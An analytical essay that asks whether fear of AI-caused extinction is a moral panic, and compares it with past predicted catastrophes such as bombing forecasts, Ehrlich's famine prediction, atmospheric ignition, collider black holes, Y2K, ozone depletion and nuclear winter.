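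Garland distinguishes disapproval of moral threats from fear of "material hazards", such as nuclear disaster. Fear of extinction is the second kind. But he warns against drawing the line too sharply, because arguments about hazards often turn into arguments about how people ought to live. Coxon, for example, is already making a moral charge in saying that AI companies are "gambling with our lives".

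Scholars disagree about what counts as a moral panic. A reference article from EBSCO, a library database company, excludes the fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the attacks did not threaten a specific social value. Garland thinks the reaction did meet the criteria. He thinks sociologists avoided the term at first partly because they were unsure of the danger, but mainly because it seemed indecent to express scepticism when there were so many victims.

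### The "inverted panic"

In Cohen's model, respectable outsiders raise the alarm about other people's behaviour. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic about AI inverts this, because its main promoters are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that build the technology. The folk devil is also an imaginary machine rather than a marginal group of people. The public projects this machine, with its human traits and enormous powers, onto commercial software. They think the warnings work as advertising, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful.

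Luccioni and LaCroix are right that the warnings come from an unexpected source, but it is less clear that "moral panic" is still the right name. Goode and Ben-Yehuda discuss a similar possibility, the "elite-engineered" panic, in which an elite stirs up fear over an issue it knows to be exaggerated, to draw attention away from problems it cannot or will not solve. To place fear of AI in this category, a critic would have to show that the executives do not believe their own warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix describe how the companies benefit, which does not show what the executives believe.

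Garland recalls a closer precedent, in which producers of Acid House music tried to provoke a moral panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves because they wanted the publicity. But the producers left the warnings to other people, while AI companies issue warnings themselves. The AI companies also took up an alarm that existed before they did, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most alarmed people now writing, do not run an AI company.

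The accusers, the accused and the kind of harm have all changed, so little of Cohen's model still applies except the style of the news coverage and the claim that people are overreacting.

### Why the label cannot settle the size of the danger

Goode and Ben-Yehuda write that the whole concept "rests on disproportionality". Showing that a fear is out of proportion requires comparing it with an estimate of the danger that does not depend on the fear.

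Goode shows how to check for exaggeration, using LSD as an example. In 1966 a New Jersey official called the drug "the greatest threat facing the country today" and said it was more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The press falsely reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind, and the journal *Science* printed a poor study that claimed the drug damaged chromosomes. Goode could compare these claims with later research and with the harm done by alcohol, which caused far less outrage at the time. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* likewise treats exaggeration as something sociologists can examine empirically.

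Nobody can make that comparison for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases to count. The appropriate level of concern depends on a probability that people dispute. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction corresponds to

0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000 expected deaths,

while a 10 percent chance corresponds to 800 million. The same headlines and open letters might be excessive in the first case and feeble in the second. Luccioni and LaCroix describe a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms", but the harm AI has done so far does not measure what a future system might do.

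A critic can still check individual stories, as Goode did. False reports about escaped programs would show that the coverage is unreliable, but the danger could still be large, since careless reporters can exaggerate a real threat. Goode says that disproportionate concern about an activity does not make it harmless. According to Critcher, Cohen similarly conceded in 2002 that calling something a moral panic does not mean the problem doesn't exist.

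A popular argument is that the fear of AI extinction is a panic, that panics exaggerate, and that the danger must therefore be small. If "panic" has Goode and Ben-Yehuda's meaning, calling the fear a panic assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. If it has Orben's broader meaning, the fear may have been a panic at some moments, but it no longer follows that panics exaggerate. People who are alarmed can't settle the question by definition either, because a fear can meet none of the criteria for a moral panic and still be mistaken.

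Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to write one debunking the fear of child pornography on the internet. Jenkins believed the material was rare, but after investigating he concluded that it was "a substantial presence" and that the public was too little concerned.

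## Predicted catastrophes that were ruled out or did not come

Historians can compare some older fears with an independent measure of the danger, which nobody can yet do for the fear of AI extinction. Casualty records disproved the forecast that bombers would end European civilisation, and harvests disproved the forecast of unstoppable famine in the 1970s. Physicists calculated that a nuclear bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere and, later, that a particle collider would not produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The fear of "grey goo", the self-copying microscopic machines that worried Bill Joy, faded without anyone disproving it.

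### The bomber and the first popular apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor argues in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) that the public began to expect technology to destroy civilisation only after the First World War. He finds no such popular fear in the early Industrial Revolution, or even after the 1860s, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. The nearest case was the "coal question", the worry that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, but he thinks this hardly reached the public.

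Landau-Taylor's date seems right for mass politics but too late for the idea. In the 1890s the Polish banker Jan Bloch argued in a widely discussed book that modern weapons would turn a great war into a stalemate ending in famine and the break-up of society. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War in the Air* (1908), bombing from airships brings down civilisation worldwide. Both books had many readers before 1914, but neither produced anything like the disarmament movement of the 1920s, which Landau-Taylor cites as evidence that the fear had become popular. If he is roughly right, the fear spread after people had seen what new weapons could do in a war, and is not a timeless habit of mind.

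Landau-Taylor also claims that people between the wars usually feared weapons in general rather than one particular weapon. British evidence counts against this. Stanley Baldwin, the leader of the Conservative Party, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) reports that both the government and the Labour opposition treated this as received wisdom in a later debate. They disagreed only about whether it proved that Britain needed as many bombers as its rivals or that bombers were futile.

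The historian Brett Holman transcribed Baldwin's reasoning in full for Airminded (2007). Baldwin expected bombers to fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so a town's defenders would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud, for a few aircraft, and would miss most of them. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He told the young men of Europe that their civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, mainly from the air, unless they turned against the weapon as a matter of conscience. He saw some hope in abolishing air forces, if nations could also find a way to control civil aircraft.

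In 1924 the British Air Staff assumed that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people, a figure based on German raids in 1917 and 1918. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy (Titmuss, 1950), describes how departments multiplied each new estimate of German bomb tonnage by 50. By 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the number came from. Planners later raised it to 72 because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities.

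| | Expected before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,600 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in night raids on large cities |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

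The total weight of bombs does not explain the error in the death toll. The forecast of 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured, at fifty casualties per ton, implies

1,800,000 / 50 = 36,000 tons.

Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom, but it took more than five years, and each ton hurt far fewer people than officials had assumed. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, Titmuss gives some of the credit to government measures to protect civilians and notes that Germany did not attack at the outbreak of war. But he thinks the gap between forecast and outcome is too wide for technical explanations alone, and he also blames weak evidence that officials accepted uncritically and a general overestimate of German air power. The warning was badly exaggerated, but it was partly useful because fear of bombing led the government to prepare.

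Baldwin's claim that bombers would get through held up better than his prediction that they would finish a civilisation. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that by 1936, when he was prime minister, he could report "valuable progress" against air attack. Radar soon showed defenders where to look for bombers, but many still reached London at night in 1940. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in all of Europe between 1939 and 1945, the number that British officials had expected to die at home in sixty days.

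Officials also prepared for mass panic, but homelessness proved to be the larger problem. A group of eminent psychiatrists had warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic and hysteria within six months. Few people had planned for the homeless. Titmuss calculates that for every civilian the bombs killed, they drove 35 people from their homes, many only temporarily.

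### A famine with a date

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. A revised edition changed the period to "the 1970s and 1980s".

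Paul Ehrlich's prediction relied on an argument made in 1798 by the economist Thomas Malthus, that population would always outgrow the food supply. Once it did, hunger would push up the death rate until the survivors could feed themselves. Ehrlich accepted that farmers could produce more, but he thought this would only delay the disaster unless governments also controlled births. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a fairly sympathetic obituary, says that such warnings seemed at least plausible in 1968. It also mentions his claim that England would not exist in 2000.

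The predicted famine did not come. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia killed a great many people in those two decades, but nothing close to hundreds of millions. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, gives figures for a longer period. World population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, while the share of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024. The annual death rate fell from 12 per thousand to 8. This slightly overstates the improvement, because a population with many young people has a low death rate even if its health is poor. But life expectancy, which does not depend on a population's age mix, rose from 57 years to 73.

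Ehrlich's main mistake was underestimating plant breeders. New varieties of wheat and rice gave much larger harvests when farmers supplied them with fertiliser and water, a change called the green revolution. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, so the forecast was already failing when the book came out. Ehrlich had said that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India added about that many by the early 1980s and fed them, though often poorly.

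Ehrlich later conceded that he had overstated his case, according to a summary on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site. He added that famine had been avoided partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged. That defence may support his general argument about population, but it does not excuse the forecast, because he had said that people would starve whatever anyone did.

Critics also often cite a bet that Ehrlich lost. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of five metals would cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. The inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07. The bet is weaker evidence than the harvests, because metals can become cheaper while people go hungry.

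The false alarm also caused harm. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) attacks a scientific journal's tribute to Ehrlich for leaving out his support for pressing India to sterilise men who had already had several children.

### Setting fire to the air

Survivors can check whether a forecast of mass death came true. If the forecast is that an experiment will kill everyone, scientists have to assess it before running the experiment. Physicists faced this problem while designing the atomic bomb. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller, one of the bomb's designers, worried that the heat of the explosion might start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere.

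Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would collide so hard that some would fuse and release energy. That energy would heat the neighbouring air, whose nuclei would fuse in turn. But hot air also loses energy, mainly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it. The safety factor is therefore

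safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production,

and the fire dies if this stays above 1.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked out this balance in report LA-602. Where they were uncertain, they chose the assumption that made the air more dangerous. They supposed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and would release the most energy that any such reaction could. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the air grew hotter, to "a value of only about 1.6", in a passage quoted by Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* That margin is thin by engineering standards, but it applied at about 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb then planned could make a large mass of air, and the calculation used exaggerated reaction rates.

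The physicists also found that light leaving a large fireball would bounce off hot electrons and carry away some of their energy, which would slow the reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that this energy loss would stop a chain reaction even in a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the date of LA-602 and its last page. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote it in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Physicists certainly had calculations before the test, but he is not sure they used the same reasoning. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, later said he "didn't believe" from "the first minute" that it could ignite the air, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might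 Blow Up the World*. He also said he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's early figures. LA-602 ends by admitting a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, did that further work in 1979, calculating what it would take for a nuclear explosion to ignite a planet's air or oceans. They found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to set them off.

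### Black holes and the cosmic-ray argument

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, revived the question in 2008. It smashes protons together at very high energies, and in some theories with extra dimensions of space, such collisions can create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once through a process called Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this process, and in 2001 two theorists had proposed using a collider to test whether it happens. Critics reasonably asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. That year, two of the critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in an American court to stop the collider, fearing that a black hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

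The main reply was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with far more energy than a collider can supply. If such collisions produced anything that destroys planets, the Moon would no longer exist.

The argument has two gaps. First, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two protons colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Second, there is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Even if most planets had been destroyed in this way, the surviving observers would still find their own planet intact.

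In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that physicists had overlooked this effect in the safety case for an earlier American collider, which had been running for five years by then. They repaired the argument with Earth's age. If planets were destroyed often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster was likely to have happened, but Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

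For black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then closed the gap about speed. They set out three lines of defence in 2008:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay almost immediately.
2. If they did not decay, those made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them long ago. To be a new danger, a black hole would have to be stable and yet able to shed its charge, which is an unlikely combination.
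3. If stable, neutral black holes existed anyway, they would either grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to trap even fast black holes, and astronomers can see old ones that have survived.

The evidence from distant stars also avoids the selection effect, because astronomers would have survived the loss of a white dwarf and noticed that such stars were missing. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The collider has since run for years without detecting a black hole.

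### When the safety argument may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a figure like that at face value. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

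P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

The second half covers the cases in which the physicists have made a mistake. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such report in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

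or one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the answer would still be one in a million.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Nuclear physicists make such mistakes too. In 1954 American bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

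The weak point in the calculation is P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If a reader lowers that chance from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, the second half of the formula almost disappears and the original estimate stands. Ord and colleagues answer that a very low figure needs its own defence. They suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. Their standard seems somewhat severe for black holes, because most ways physics might be wrong would not destroy a planet, but it is still a good reason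 to distrust a probability with forty zeros.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could end the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. For a real danger, they recommend adding independent arguments. If three independent arguments each have a one in a hundred chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's three defences share authors and some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one of them. Weaver and Wood's work strengthened the case against atmospheric ignition in the same way, but nobody has even one such calculation for superintelligence.

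The formula also pulls down predictions that are close to certain. Suppose a reader in 1968 thought that Ehrlich's argument, if sound, made mass famine inevitable, but gave it only an even chance of being sound. If the reader put the chance of famine at 5 percent otherwise, the total would be

1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 52.5 percent,

which is alarming but a long way from "nothing can prevent" it.

### Grey goo

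Fear of grey goo declined without a decisive calculation or a missed deadline. The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom. He asked readers to imagine one that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. The copies would copy themselves too, so after ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

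of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, provided they did not run out of raw materials first. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to feed on almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build such a machine. Real bacteria also double quickly, but food shortages and competition with each other have kept them from consuming the planet. In a 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying machines of this size were possible. They thought regulators should worry about more immediate matters, such as whether loose nanoparticles are toxic.

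Drexler revised the warning that year in a paper with Chris Phoenix, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They argued that a factory working at the scale of atoms would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. It could be a fixed device that depends on its owner for power and prepared chemicals, and it could no more escape than a desktop printer. A machine that survived on what it found around it would also have to find its own fuel and digest whatever it met. Engineers would have to add those abilities on purpose, so a laboratory would be very unlikely to produce grey goo by accident. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term.

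Drexler and Phoenix withdrew only part of the warning, because they still thought someone might one day build runaway replicators deliberately. Strictly speaking, the prediction of grey goo remains open, since nobody has shown that physics forbids it and Drexler never gave a date by which it would happen.

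## Predicted catastrophes that were averted, remain possible or were ignored

A predicted disaster may fail to arrive because people prevented it or because the prediction was wrong. To tell which, someone has to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted. Atmospheric scientists have done this for the ozone layer. The evidence is much poorer for the computer fault feared at the start of 2000, and people still argue about whether that alarm was justified.

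### The year-2000 date fault

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. Memory for a large IBM computer cost around $1 per byte in the early 1960s and about $1 per million bytes in the late 1990s, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The programmers assumed owners would replace the software long before the century ended, but many owners kept it. In 1999 a program could find the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99, which gives 64. In 2000 it would subtract 35 from 00 and get −35. Pensions, loans and maintenance schedules relied on calculations like this.

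In popular accounts of the Y2K bug, planes would fall from the sky and missiles would launch themselves. Engineers did find faults before 2000, including some in medical devices, electricity controls and airport runway lights. They could test a system by setting its clock forward. To repair it, they either rewrote years with four digits or programmed the system to treat, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The second method was quicker, but it only postponed the fault, in this example until 2030.

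The United States spent about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide. When the date came, organisations reported hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare payments arrived late, an American spy satellite system worked less well than usual, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage.

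Countries that had done much less to prepare for Y2K also had little disruption. A student columnist in The Harvard Crimson pointed out that Italy had spent far less than the United States and "did just fine". The Senate's Y2K committee admitted that this was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Outsiders knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were. Countries that started late used tools and experience others had already developed, and did more in the last two months of 1999 than observers noticed. Multinational companies fixed their foreign sites, and many organisations kept extra staff on standby or ran equipment by hand. Some faults also went unreported. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

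These explanations are plausible, but the committee had urged Americans to prepare and had an interest in believing that the money was well spent. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports another defence from Congressman Stephen Horn, that company boards would never have allowed firms to waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But the boards relied on the same forecasts as everyone else, and one important forecast was badly wrong. Around the beginning of 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and lifts, to fail. Tests late that year suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

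The Y2K fault in business software was real, and repairing it almost certainly prevented a great many wrong bills and missed payments. The experience of those who started repairs late suggests that Americans could have bought much of this protection for less. It also makes it unlikely that society was ever close to collapse, so the larger alarm was probably false.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. This layer of the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

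Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which no one, including Molina and Rowland, had predicted. Ice clouds that form in the extreme cold of polar winter turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which rapidly destroy ozone when sunlight returns. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) identifies man-made chemicals as the main cause of the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required only cuts in CFC production, but they later strengthened it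 into a ban on most uses, and every country has ratified it.

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a "world avoided" to estimate what the treaty prevented. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals had kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the sunburning radiation reaching northern cities in summer had more than doubled. That radiation would have caused far more skin cancer and damaged crops. The simulation probably overstates what the treaty achieved, because governments would surely have acted eventually, as the losses mounted. But CFCs last for decades, so even after a late ban the damage would have lasted for most of a lifetime.

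The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Researchers attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. They expected the hole to recover by the 2070s. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

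The treaty still lets factories use the banned chemicals as ingredients for other products. Reimann (2026) finds that about 3.6 percent of the chemicals produced for this use leak into the air, while forecasters had assumed 0.5 percent. If leaks continue at that rate, they could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. MIT puts the new date at 2073 instead of 2066, using a different measure of recovery from the one in the 2022 assessment.

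Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium cites the replacement of CFCs as an example of industry coping with a problem that doomsayers said would ruin the world. Industry did invent the substitutes, but companies had little reason to switch until the warning led governments to restrict CFCs.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Unlike the chemists who warned about CFCs, the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s were asking for limits on their own work. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread a cancer-causing gene from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment in 1971.

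By 1973 other laboratories had made gene-splicing much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists appear to have complied, although the letter had no legal force. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. Researchers would match the laboratory's security to the estimated danger and, for riskier work, also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

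In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions proposed for recombinant DNA research into rules that set four levels of laboratory security and banned some experiments. Critics thought scientists should not regulate themselves. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier work at Harvard for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

In the late 1970s government scientists tested a scenario close to the one originally feared. They put the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Other specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain had lost so many abilities that it could not easily be made to cause epidemics. The institutes began to loosen the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little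 special approval.

Researchers have since carried out an enormous number of such experiments without causing the epidemic that Berg's critics feared. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, harm should have become more common once the containment was gone. The accident that people imagined in 1974 was therefore probably never likely. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. But the signatories had no good evidence either way when they gave up months of work for the pause. The mouse experiments were reassuring about harmless laboratory bacteria, but they do not apply to work that deliberately changes a dangerous virus, which is a separate dispute and still unresolved.

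### Nuclear war and its near misses

Historians have to study the occasions when nuclear deterrence nearly failed, because nobody can test it the way biologists could test their rules, by loosening them and watching what happened.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the submarine's exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the weapon, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped talk him out of using it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

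On 9 November 1979, the screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack. An exercise program had sent a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

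On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

A defender of deterrence can point out that people caught the error each time, as they were supposed to. The checks in 1979 worked much as their designers intended, but the outcomes in 1962 and 1983 seem to have depended more on who was present. None of these incidents gives a reliable probability of nuclear war, because nobody knows how often a different officer would have made the same choice, or how many further checks a mistaken order would have had to pass.

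The absence of nuclear war does tell us something about the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would have been

0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 46 percent.

The chance of such a long peace would have been about 93 percent if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, and only about 2 percent if it were 5 percent a year. The long peace is strong evidence against a risk as high as 5 percent, but it favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about two to one. A risk of 1 percent a year is still serious, because it adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

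Some forecasts failed. In 1960 the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that, unless the arms race was restrained, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. No such explosion had happened by 1970. Snow was wrong about the certainty and the date, but the weapons he worried about still exist.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might kill more people than the bombs. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but a very intense fire can carry soot much higher. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes it rise further. If it reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, it can stay for years and spread around the world. The ground below then gets colder and drier, and harvests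 fail in countries that had no part in the war.

"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions", published in 1983, estimated in its main case that a 5,000-megaton war would cool the middle of the continents to between −15 and −25 °C. A companion paper by Paul Ehrlich and others said that human extinction could not be excluded. But the climate model behind these temperatures treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds, seasons or the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a model that included all three and found much milder cooling, closer to a "nuclear fall" than a nuclear winter. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable. They still thought that disrupted farming and trade could kill more people than the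 explosions.

Newer climate models revived the alarm. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people would die after a war between Russia and the United States. They assumed that 150 million tonnes of soot would enter the stratosphere and that international food trade would stop, then calculated how many people would be without food by the end of the second year. For a much smaller war between India and Pakistan, the same method gave about 250 million to 2.5 billion deaths, depending mostly on the amount of soot.

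The dissenters dispute the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated a burning city in detail, and most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Alan Robock and others who had predicted severe cooling replied that Reisner's team had chosen an area with too little fuel for a firestorm to form. A third team, at the Livermore laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the city contained.

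Real fires give mixed evidence about nuclear winter. Sagan warned in 1991 that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in much of South Asia, but the smoke did not rise high enough. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, and Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites satellite observations of it lifting itself, as the theory requires. Palladium cites the same fires as evidence against the theory, because the smoke cleared much sooner than models had predicted. Both observations are correct, but forest smoke contains a smaller share of black soot than smoke from burning oil and plastics, so neither applies directly to a burning city.

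In 2021, the US Congress asked for a new assessment of nuclear war's environmental effects (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) included no climate modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It proposed four wars for others to simulate, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The committee thought a country was more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it, and criticised earlier studies for assuming stockpiles that no longer exist.

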